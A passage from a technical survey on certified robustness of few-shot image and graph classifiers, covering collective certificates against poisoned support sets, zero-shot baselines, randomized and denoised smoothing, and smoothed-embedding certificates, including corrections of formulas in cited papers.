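Counting query by query is too conservative when the attacker must use the same poisoned support set for every query. A collective certificate instead bounds how many predictions a single poisoned set can change.

Suppose a task has several classes, $T=2$, and two queries, a dog and a bird. Each query's own class has a score of 1.0, which one alteration can raise to 1.2 and two can raise to 1.6. Every other class has a score of 1.5, which one alteration can lower to 1.4 and two can lower to 1.3. Two altered dogs can change the answer for the dog query, since 1.6 is above 1.5, and two altered birds can change the answer for the bird query. Neither query can be certified on its own, so the query-by-query certified accuracy is 0%.

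| Where the attacker spends the budget | Dog query | Bird query |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | May change | Safe |
| Two birds | Safe | May change |
| One dog, one bird | Safe | Safe |
| Two examples of other classes | Safe | Safe |

No row changes both answers, so at least one of the two stays correct and the collective certified accuracy is 50%.

LeFCert-C, the collective version of LeFCert, does this calculation by brute force. It lists every way to distribute up to $T$ alterations over the classes, counts the queries whose certificate fails under each, and takes the largest count. With five classes and $T=4$, there are only 126 distributions to check, because the bounds depend on how many examples of each class the attacker alters, not on which ones. For bagging, it does matter which examples are altered, and Chen and colleagues show that computing the exact collective certificate is NP-hard.

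LeFCert-C is still conservative in two ways. It lets the attacker choose different replacement pictures for each query, as long as the number per class stays the same. The published algorithm also gives every rival class the whole budget left over from the predicted class, even if the distribution being checked assigns that budget to other classes. For example, if two altered cats could also change the dog query's answer, the algorithm would count that query as lost even when the attacker altered two birds and no cats. Using the number of pictures actually altered in each rival class instead would keep the proof valid and could certify more.

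As *Run-Off Election* points out, this kind of collective certificate applies to accuracy on a test set and doesn't certify any particular query. In the example, the user knows that one answer will survive but not which one, so a doctor with a single patient's scan needs the query-by-query certificate.

### Results

The 5-way 10-shot image tasks from the previous section paired each of ten support sets with one query per class. On these tasks, LeFCert's certified accuracy at $T=3$ was 0.96 on CIFAR-FS, 0.92 on *tiered*ImageNet and 0.84 on the CUB200-2011 birds. Over the three data sets, LeFCert certified 136 of 150 queries and FCert certified 104, a difference too large for the small sample to explain. Without an attack, LeFCert was also at least as accurate as FCert. At $T=5$ and above, all of LeFCert's certified accuracies are zero.

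The gains on the two citation networks are similar. At $T=3$, LeFCert reached 0.45 on Cora and 0.49 on CiteSeer, compared with 0.31 and 0.19 for FCert. Here the class name is a sentence stating the paper's topic, and GraphCLIP embeds each paper together with its neighbours in the network.

Lai and colleagues feed GraphCLIP everything within three links of a paper, so an attacker who edits one support paper in the shared network could also change the embeddings of other support papers and of the query. The proof does not account for either change. The certificate can be relied on only if the user stores each paper's neighbourhood separately, so that altering one leaves the others unchanged.

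For the collective certificate, Lai and colleagues used one support set per data set and 100 queries per class. These are the certified accuracies at $T=4$.

| Data set | FCert | LeFCert | LeFCert-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| *tiered*ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Cora | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| CiteSeer | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Class names account for 53 of the 57 points in the rise from 37% to 94% on CIFAR-FS that Lai and colleagues emphasise. Collective counting adds most where many queries have only a small margin, and on CiteSeer it doubles the certified accuracy. It would also work with FCert's bounds, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* derives a collective certificate for DPA. At $T=5$ LeFCert-C's certified accuracy drops to zero too, because the attacker can alter half of one class and the bounds cannot rule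 out that this draws every query to it.

The extra computation is modest. On CIFAR-FS the collective test took 5.95 seconds with LeFCert-C and 2.42 with LeFCert.

### Would the class names alone do as well?

Lai and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops when they remove the class names by setting $\lambda = 0$. They don't report the opposite test, removing the support examples, which would leave the zero-shot classifier. Its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every $T$, even if the attacker replaces all 50 pictures. Any certificate for a classifier with access to class names should have to beat this baseline, but the paper's result tables omit it. The paper mentions zero-shot classification only as background, calling its performance "limited" for lack of training on the new task.

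Published figures suggest that it isn't limited on these benchmarks. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette, 2024) tested CLIP on 10,000 5-way tasks using only class names. CLIP classified 98.48% of queries correctly on CIFAR-FS and 99.38% on MiniImageNet, another subset of ImageNet. It reached 91.96% on the CUB birds in tasks with five or more classes. *GraphCLIP* (2024) reports zero-shot accuracies on the citation networks of 67.31% across all seven Cora topics and 63.13% across all six CiteSeer topics. Choosing among five topics should be somewhat easier.

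| Data set | LeFCert, no attack | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ | Zero-shot, any $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |
| *tiered*ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.99 (MiniImageNet) |
| CUB200-2011 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.92 (five or more classes) |
| Cora | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 (seven classes) |
| CiteSeer | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.63 (six classes) |

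At $T=3$, the zero-shot classifier is ahead on all five data sets. On CIFAR-FS and *tiered*ImageNet, the support set doesn't seem to help even without an attack. Ferragu and colleagues found the same when they averaged predictions from class names with those from five pictures per class: accuracy stayed at 98.5% on CIFAR-FS and fell from 99.4% to 98.9% on MiniImageNet. The support set does help on Cora, where LeFCert has a clear lead without an attack, but altering one example removes nearly all of that lead. On the bird data set, LeFCert's lead at $T=1$ is one query in 50, and the zero-shot figure comes from harder tasks.

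The comparison isn't exact because Ferragu and colleagues used ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, while Lai and colleagues don't name their encoder, which may well be weaker. FCert with ten pictures per class reached only 88% on CIFAR-FS without an attack, whereas Ferragu and colleagues got 96.5% by averaging the embeddings of five pictures. A weaker encoder would lower the zero-shot accuracy as well. CLIP's training data also overlaps with CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS, which raises its accuracy there, but LeFCert would benefit too because it uses the same class names. Running the zero-shot classifier with Lai and colleagues' encoder and queries would settle this in a few minutes. Until someone does, the evidence shows that class names resist poisoning, but not that combining them with pictures as LeFCert does is better than using the names alone.

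Names work this well only if the encoder represents them well and the task has few classes. *A streamlined Approach to Multimodal Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning for Fine-Grained Datasets* (2024) reports 44.4% for zero-shot CLIP on the CUB birds in a test with many more species. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) reports an average zero-shot accuracy of 35.69% on categories of document pages. Ferragu and colleagues found that pictures worked much better than names on several data sets.

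| Data set | Class names only | Support pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 6.5% | 69.0% |
| Fungi | 23.2% | 59.4% |
| Traffic signs | 46.3% | 67.0% |
| CUB birds | 92.0% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | 84.4% | 81.5% |

Omniglot's labels have the form "Tagalog character 1", where the number is arbitrary, so the name carries almost no information about the shape. The scientific names of fungi are probably too rare in CLIP's training data to help. More examples can also widen the gap between accuracy with and without examples. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025), the method that did best with sixteen examples per class averaged 62.3% accuracy with none, 74.4% with four and 82.5% with sixteen.

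A user can therefore choose between the two classifiers by measuring the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on labelled validation queries and comparing it with the few-shot classifier's certified accuracy at the largest $T$ that seems realistic. A certified accuracy of 30% would be enough to beat the zero-shot classifier on the fungi, but on 5-way CIFAR-FS it would have to exceed 98%. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound, so a user who cares more about typical performance than about the guarantee might accept a somewhat lower figure. If the attacker could alter half or more of a class's support examples, the current certificates for support examples guarantee nothing, and only the zero-shot classifier has a guarantee.

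That guarantee covers only the support set. *ZeroGAR* (2026) benchmarks attacks on zero-shot graph models, which use no support set. It changed the links and text of the graphs to be classified. GraphCLIP's accuracy on Cora fell from 53.5% to 44.1% as the changes to the links grew.

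## Certifying against an altered query by voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction against changes to the query without computing how far the query's embedding can move. The user makes thousands of copies of the query, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common class as the prediction. A small change to the query hardly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can shift only a small share of the votes.

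In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how much a query can change without altering the result of the vote. Two earlier papers had proved guarantees for the same procedure, but only for smaller changes.

### From vote shares to a radius

Fix the support set $D$ and write $f(x) = M(x; D)$ for the class that the few-shot classifier gives to $x$. The smoothed classifier $F$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

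$$F(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian and independent for every pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_a$ be the probability of the winning class $a$ and $p_b$ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem guarantees that $F$ still answers $a$ for every query at an l2 distance below

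$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. It is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and 2.33 for $p = 0.99$.

The proof is easiest with two classes, where $p_b = 1 - p_a$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$. Suppose $F$ answers "dog" and the attacker moves the query by $\delta$. We know nothing about $f$ except that it labels a share $p_a$ of the noisy copies of $x$ "dog". The proof looks for the worst $f$ with this property, the one that labels the fewest noisy copies of $x + \delta$ "dog". At any point $z$, the density of the shifted noise divided by that of the original noise is

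$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x) - \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ answers "dog" where this ratio is lowest, so its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. (This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.) To contain a share $p_a$ of the original noise, the "dog" side has to extend a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$ beyond $x$. Moving the query by $\delta$ uses up $\|\delta\|_2$ of that distance, and the probability of "dog" becomes

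$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$. Any other $f$ loses no more votes than this one, so the radius holds for every $f$. With more classes, the same argument also bounds the votes another class can gain.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_a$ and $p_b$ alone, because the classifier could be the worst-case $f$. For a two-class linear classifier, $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary. The dog query at (0.4, 0.3) from the first section is 0.4 away from the boundary $z_1 = 0$. If we treat its two coordinates as pixels and set $\sigma = 0.25$, the probability of "dog" is $\Phi(0.4/0.25) = 0.945$, and the formula gives $R = 0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.4$. A real few-shot head is linear in the embedding but not in the pixels, so the true distance to the boundary may be larger than $R$.

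The guarantee applies only to the vote $F$, so a user who certifies $F$ but then answers queries with a single noise-free pass through $f$ has no guarantee. The user also doesn't need the original query. If the query that arrives has radius $R$ and the attacker moved it by less than $R$, $F$ would have given the original the same answer.

### Counting the votes

The exact probabilities can't be computed for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies to choose a candidate class, then draw $n$ fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that class. They use fresh copies because the leading class in a sample tends to have an inflated count in that sample. From the count they compute a lower bound $\underline{p_a}$ that holds with probability $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is usually 0.001. They use $1 - \underline{p_a}$ as the upper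 bound on $p_b$ and report the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_a})$. If $\underline{p_a}$ is one half or less, the procedure abstains and gives neither a class nor a radius.

Suppose the classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "dog", with $\sigma = 0.25$. The observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 0.58, but the true probability of "dog" could be lower. The standard (Clopper-Pearson) lower bound at $\alpha = 0.001$ is 0.9865, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9865) = 2.21$, so the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.21 = 0.55$.

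The confidence level refers to the random noise. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that is too large, so a test of 1,000 queries may contain about one false certificate. Raising the confidence level reduces the radius only slightly. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, the radius in the example would still be 0.54.

Using $1 - \underline{p_a}$ as the bound on the runner-up's probability is exact with two classes but loose with more. Suppose half of the noisy copies in a 5-way task are assigned to the right class and an eighth to each of the other four. The theorem gives a radius of 0.14 at $\sigma = 0.25$, but the procedure abstains. A user with many classes can bound $p_b$ separately if the two bounds split the error probability $\alpha$ between them.

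A user who wants only the answer needs far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues return the leading class if a statistical test shows that it is ahead of the runner-up, and abstain otherwise. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, this procedure abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates by moving the query almost as far as the radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie. The true answer stays the same, but the test can't confirm it from the sampled copies. Whoever deploys the classifier has to decide how to handle queries on which it abstains.

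The number of copies also limits the radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is below 1 however good the classifier is. These are the largest radii that unanimous votes can certify at $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p_a$ | Radius, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Radius, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Radius, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
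| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises the cap by only a fifth. The cap also rises in proportion to the noise level, but noisier copies are harder to classify.

### Any few-shot classifier will do

The theorem requires only that $f$ stay the same for all noisy copies and for every altered version of the query, which excludes methods that adjust the classifier to each query. Otherwise, a few-shot classifier with a fixed support set is an ordinary function from pictures to classes, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. The head can be the prototype rule, a linear probe, FCert, LeFCert or the zero-shot rule. The theorem also applies if the user has fine-tuned the encoder on the support examples, although this would invalidate most certificates against poisoning.

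The obstacle is low accuracy under noise. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves a 224 × 224 colour image by an l2 distance of about 97, roughly 175 times the certified radius in the example, and foundation models see few such noisy images in training. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) smoothed the zero-shot classifier of PLIP, a CLIP-type model for microscope images of tissue, on a nine-class task. Its accuracy without an attack was 56.6% at the low noise that suffices for small radii, but 11.0%, about the same as guessing, at the higher noise needed for radii of 1 and above.

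Cohen and colleagues trained their whole network on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Few-shot users choose a foundation model to avoid training a whole network.

The user can do something similar to the head alone by adding noise to the support pictures and averaging the embeddings of the noisy copies into the prototypes. With 25 support pictures and 100 copies of each, this takes a one-time 2,500 passes through the encoder. The prototypes then lie where the embeddings of noisy queries from each class tend to fall. This can't help if noise makes the classes' embeddings overlap, in which case the user has to change what the encoder receives or how it responds.

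### Denoising before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of a fixed classifier. The theorem still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as $f$. A poor denoiser lowers accuracy but can't make a certificate false. The method needed a specially trained denoiser.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced it with a ready-made diffusion model. Such a model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise of many different strengths. At step $t$ of its noise schedule, it expects a picture of the form $\sqrt{b_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-b_t}\,\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation 1. To match this with smoothing noise, find the step where

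$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-b_t}{b_t},$$

multiply the noisy query by $\sqrt{b_t}$, run the denoiser once and classify the result. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances. Noise of 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5, so $b_t = 0.8$. The resulting radius has to be halved again, and a user who forgets this will report twice the true value.

Diffusion models normally generate a picture in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better for denoising the copies. It produces a blurry but faithful picture, whereas the full process adds sharp details that can belong to another class. A more recent sampler that adds no fresh noise raised accuracy on small photographs at $\sigma = 1$ from 50.8% with the single step to 54.0%, but it needs 35 passes through the diffusion model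 for each copy.

They used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, an image classifier with 305 million parameters that is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet pictures. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
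| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros are due to the cap. With 10,000 copies, noise of 0.25 can't certify any radius above 0.80, even for a perfect classifier. Papers usually report the result from the best noise level at each radius, here 71.1% at 0.5 and 54.3% at 1, but no single classifier in the table achieves both. A user has to pick one noise level and gets the results in that row at every radius.

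Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied the errors left by the denoiser. If it estimates the noise as $\tilde\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$ (both with standard deviation 1), the classifier receives $x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \tilde\varepsilon)$. The leftover error grows with $\sigma$ and differs from anything in the classifier's training data. They fine-tuned the classifier on denoised pictures, choosing noise that made it fail rather than random noise. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% without fine-tuning, 68% after fine-tuning with random noise and 74% with their method. At radius 1, it was 54%, 59% and 64%. They certified only 100 pictures, so the gain over random noise is six pictures at radius 0.5 and five at radius 1. Their fine-tuning also needs a large labelled data set,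 so a few-shot user could benefit only from an encoder that somebody else had fine-tuned this way.

### Learning prompts under noise

Hussein and colleagues adapt CoOp, which learns the wording around the class names and leaves both encoders unchanged. They add noise of several strengths to 16 labelled images per class and train five tokens so that the model classifies the noisy images correctly. They use the same tokens at every noise level. On the tissue task, this gave the following certified accuracies in percent.

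| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | 49.4 | 38.2 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| Prompts learned from clean pictures | 66.7 | 56.0 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 26.0 |
| Prompts learned from noisy pictures | 78.2 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 |

Prompts learned from clean images did worse than the zero-shot classifier from radius 0.5 to 0.75, so the benefit at those radii comes from the noise in the training images. Prompts learned from noisy images were clearly better than the denoiser up to radius 0.5 and almost equal to it from 0.75 upwards.

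Two other variants in the paper tune the prompt on the query itself, which makes their certificates invalid. Both take one gradient step that makes the predictions for 100 noisy copies more confident and more alike. The variant that starts from the few-shot prompts has much higher figures than those prompts alone, with 81.0% at radius 0.25 and 73.2% at 0.75. The other starts without labelled pictures and reaches only 49.0% and 29.0%. An altered query would lead to a different prompt and so to a different $f$, but the theorem compares votes of the same $f$ at both points. The tuning also pushes the noisy copies towards agreement, which inflates the count that sets the radius. A valid certificate would require making the tuning part of $f$ and repeating it separately for each noisy copy that votes. With 10,000 votes and 100 copies for each tuning step, that means a million extra passes for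 one query.

The results on chest X-rays are hard to interpret even for the valid variant. On a two-class Covid task, the few-shot prompts reached 47.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but their accuracy without an attack was only 52.0%. A classifier that labels every noisy image "Covid" would score about the same on balanced classes, and its certificates would be as large as the number of copies allows. The diffusion denoiser reached only 6.0% at the same radius, which suggests that a denoiser has to be trained on the kind of image it cleans.

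### Small additions to a frozen encoder

Learned prompts are one form of parameter-efficient tuning, which trains a few added parameters and keeps the model's own fixed. These prompts require a text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead adds small networks on the image side. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the noisy picture before it reaches the encoder, and another small network corrects the embedding afterwards. Both learn, without labels, to bring the embedding of a noisy picture close to that of the clean one. The paper is mainly about averaging embeddings, a different method with its own certificate, but it also reports results for ordinary voting with the same added networks, at $\sigma = 0.5$ and with 10,000 copies.

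| Frozen encoder | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 79.0% | 73.3% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 86.2% | 80.9% | 75.0% | 67.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 76.6% | 71.0% | 63.5% | 54.5% |

SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are later models of the same type as CLIP. The figures are strong, but the task was easier than the ImageNet tests above, with 50 classes instead of 1,000. It also wasn't a few-shot task, because Xia and colleagues trained the added networks and the head on 5,000 pictures, 100 for each tested class. The added networks are trained without labels, so they could in principle carry over to new classes, and a user could then fit a head to a handful of examples. Xia and colleagues didn't test this for classification.

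Hussein and colleagues' results are the only ones in this section from a classifier that learned its classes from a few examples, and 16 per class is at the upper end of what "few-shot" usually means. The ImageNet figures don't show what certified accuracy to expect on a 5-way 5-shot task, so the user has to measure it on the task itself. Choosing among five classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, but five examples define a class less well than a full training set does.

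### Thousands of passes per query

Each vote needs a pass through the encoder and often another through a denoiser. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies on a 2018 graphics card, so 500 test queries would take about 15 hours. On a much faster card, Hussein and colleagues measured 4 minutes 40 seconds per query for diffusion denoising, 17 seconds for a specially trained denoiser and 1.9 seconds for learned prompts. Training took almost nine hours for the special denoiser and 40 seconds for the prompts.

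A user often certifies the same queries again with different classes. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) avoid most of the repeated work by storing the embeddings of all noisy copies, since CLIP's image embeddings don't depend on the class names. For a new list of names, the stored embeddings only have to be compared with the new text embeddings. This made certification on ImageNet 46 times as fast.

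Their other exact method stores only the random seeds that reproduce the noise, not the embeddings. It uses a smaller sample, such as 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, to estimate how often the old and new classifiers disagree. If they disagree on at most a share $\zeta$ of the copies, the new radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_a} - \zeta)$. In the earlier example, disagreement on 1% of the copies would lower the radius from 0.55 to 0.50. New class names often cause more disagreement than that, and the method ran between 0.94 and 1.68 times as fast as starting over. The fastest variant, which ran 137 times as fast as starting over, fits a normal distribution to the embeddings and samples from it. Nirala and colleagues state that this variant doesn't give provable certificates, and its radius sometimes exceeded the certified one.

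Few-shot classifiers with a frozen encoder can also reuse stored embeddings, because the embeddings of a query's noisy copies don't change when the user replaces the support set, adds a class or switches from prototypes to FCert. At 512 numbers per embedding, 10,000 copies take up about 20 megabytes. If the user tries 20 heads on the same stored noise and keeps the best, the chance that at least one of the query's 20 certificates is false rises from 0.1% to as much as 2%, unless the user divides $\alpha$ by 20.

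### Distance in many dimensions

The certificate covers l2 distance, which adds up changes over the whole picture. Many attacks are instead limited by l∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. Changing each of $d$ values by $r$ gives an l2 distance of $r\sqrt{d}$, so a certified radius $R$ covers such attacks only up to $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, and a radius of 0.55 allows a change of 0.0014 per value, about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

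A cleverer analysis of the same votes wouldn't help, because Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. An attacker who may alter every value by more than $R/\sqrt{d}$ can make such a change. Nirala and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that certificates for anything other than l2 shrink at this rate and are "too small to be useful". The l1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) is never smaller than the l2 distance, so a radius of 0.55 in l2 also holds in l1.

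The loss may be smaller than the formula suggests because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger pictures tolerate more noise. In a picture enlarged from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, averaging each 4 × 4 block reduces the noise to a quarter, so the larger picture can tolerate four times the noise and have four times the l2 radius. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times as large, the permitted change per value stays the same. But this works only if the denoiser or the encoder uses the extra pixels, and a frozen encoder may not.

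### A clean support set

Throughout, $f$ is the classifier built from one particular support set. The dog query at (0.4, 0.3), with the coordinates again standing for pixels, has a certified radius of 0.4. When the attacker moves the first cat example to (0, 0), the boundary of the prototype rule shifts from $z_1 = 0$ to $z_1 = 0.5$. The unchanged query is now on the cat side, and smoothing the poisoned classifier certifies the answer "cat" with a radius of 0.1.

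## Certifying against an altered query by averaging embeddings

Voting classifies each noisy copy of the query and counts the results, so a vote certifies only one classifier. The user can instead average the embeddings of the noisy copies and classify the average. This averaging produces a smoothed encoder, whose output can move only a limited distance when the query changes by a given amount. The limit doesn't depend on the classification head, so the same averaged embedding can support certificates for prototypes, a linear probe or class names.

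*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) derives such a certificate for the prototype rule. Its bound on the embedding is correct, but the step from that bound to a radius contains two errors that can make a certificate false.

### How far the averaged embedding can move

Write $\bar g$ for the smoothed encoder:

$$\bar g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

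Suppose that every embedding $g(x)$ has length one, as CLIP's do after the usual scaling. Pautov and colleagues prove that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|\bar g(x') - \bar g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x'-x\|_2, \qquad L = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.80}{\sigma}.$$

The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $L$ is 3.19, so an attacker who changes the query by 0.1 can move the averaged embedding by at most 0.32.

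The proof looks at how fast $\bar g$ changes when the query moves in a direction $v$ of length one. For Gaussian noise, that rate is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon^\top v)\big].$$

Because $g$ always has length one, the length of this vector is at most $\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon^\top v|/\sigma^2$. The product $\varepsilon^\top v$ is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has, and its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $L$. A cruder proof would use the length of the whole noise vector, which grows with the number of pixels, and for a 224 × 224 colour picture would give a constant nearly 500 times as large.

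No constant smaller than $L$ works for every encoder. One example is an encoder that returns a vector $u$ on one side of a flat boundary and $-u$ on the other. Its noise-averaged output at distance $s$ from the boundary is $u\,(\Phi(s/\sigma) - \Phi(-s/\sigma))$, which changes at exactly the rate $L$ as the input crosses the boundary. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) proves a similar bound for nearest-neighbour image search and contains a formula of the same form.

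The bound depends on only one property of the encoder, the length of its output vectors. If those vectors vary in length, the user can rescale each one before averaging. The certificate then covers the classifier that uses the rescaled embeddings.

An alternative to averaging is to give the encoder itself a small Lipschitz constant $L$. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) proves that a classifier robust within distance $\epsilon$ in the embedding space is robust within $\epsilon/L$ in the input space. Its training method adds noise to the training data and penalises the encoder whenever it exceeds the desired constant. Because the penalty applies only at sampled points, it encourages a small constant but doesn't prove that one holds everywhere. The method also requires training the encoder, whereas averaging gives a proven constant for a frozen encoder.

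### From the embedding to a radius

The prototype rule changes its answer when the embedding crosses the boundary between two classes. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $c$ a rival. The boundary between them is the plane halfway between the prototypes $e_y$ and $e_c$, and the distance from $\bar g(x)$ to that plane is

$$m_c = \frac{\|\bar g(x)-e_c\|_2^2 - \|\bar g(x)-e_y\|_2^2}{2\,\|e_c-e_y\|_2}.$$

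To change the answer, the attacker has to move the averaged embedding by at least the smallest of these distances. The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\,\min_{c\neq y} m_c .$$

Pautov and colleagues print a different formula, whose denominator, $2\|e_c-e_y\|_2^2$, squares the distance between the prototypes. The last step of their proof gives the unsquared distance. The printed formula therefore overstates the distance to the boundary when the prototypes are less than 1 apart, and understates it, which is harmless, when they are more than 1 apart.

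They also compute the distance only for the two prototypes closest to the query, but the nearest boundary can belong to a prototype that is farther away. Suppose the averaged embedding is at (0, 0), the nearest prototype is at (0.5, 0), and the two rivals are at (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.55, 0). The first rival is closer to the embedding, at distance 0.539 against 0.55. But because it lies beside the nearest prototype, the embedding would have to move 0.1 to reach the boundary between them. The second rival is on the opposite side, and its boundary with the nearest prototype is only 0.025 away.

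| Calculation | Distance to the boundary | Certified radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Printed formula, second-closest prototype | 0.5 | 0.157 |
| Corrected denominator, second-closest prototype | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| Corrected denominator, all rivals | 0.025 | 0.008 |

If the embedding moves to (−0.03, 0), it is 0.53 from the predicted prototype and 0.52 from the one on the left, so the prediction changes. Both of the larger distances in the table are therefore wrong. The printed pseudocode uses the same denominator and also considers only two prototypes. If the code that produced the published results does the same, some of the reported radii may be too large. Anyone who reuses the method should check the denominator and the number of prototypes considered in the code.

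A later paper by a team that includes two of the same researchers corrects the denominator. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, treat recognising a speaker as a few-shot task, in which each speaker is a class with one, five or ten recordings. They scale the prototypes to length one and replace the constant $L$ with a better bound,

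$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right),$$

where $m$ is the distance to the boundary. This bound comes from the same argument as the voting radius, which works for any quantity between 0 and 1 and not only for the probability of a class. Here the quantity is $\frac12(1 + g(x)^\top u)$, where $u$ is the direction from the rival's prototype to the predicted one. It equals one half, on average over the noise, exactly when $\bar g(x)$ is on the boundary.

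The two bounds nearly agree for small margins, but the newer one certifies a larger radius when the margin is large. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $m = 0.1$, both give a radius of 0.031. With $m = 0.9$, the Lipschitz constant gives 0.28 and the newer bound gives 0.41. Korzh and colleagues still use only the two closest prototypes, which is a problem even when the prototypes are scaled to length one. The user has to compute $m$ for every rival and take the smallest.

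### Estimating the average

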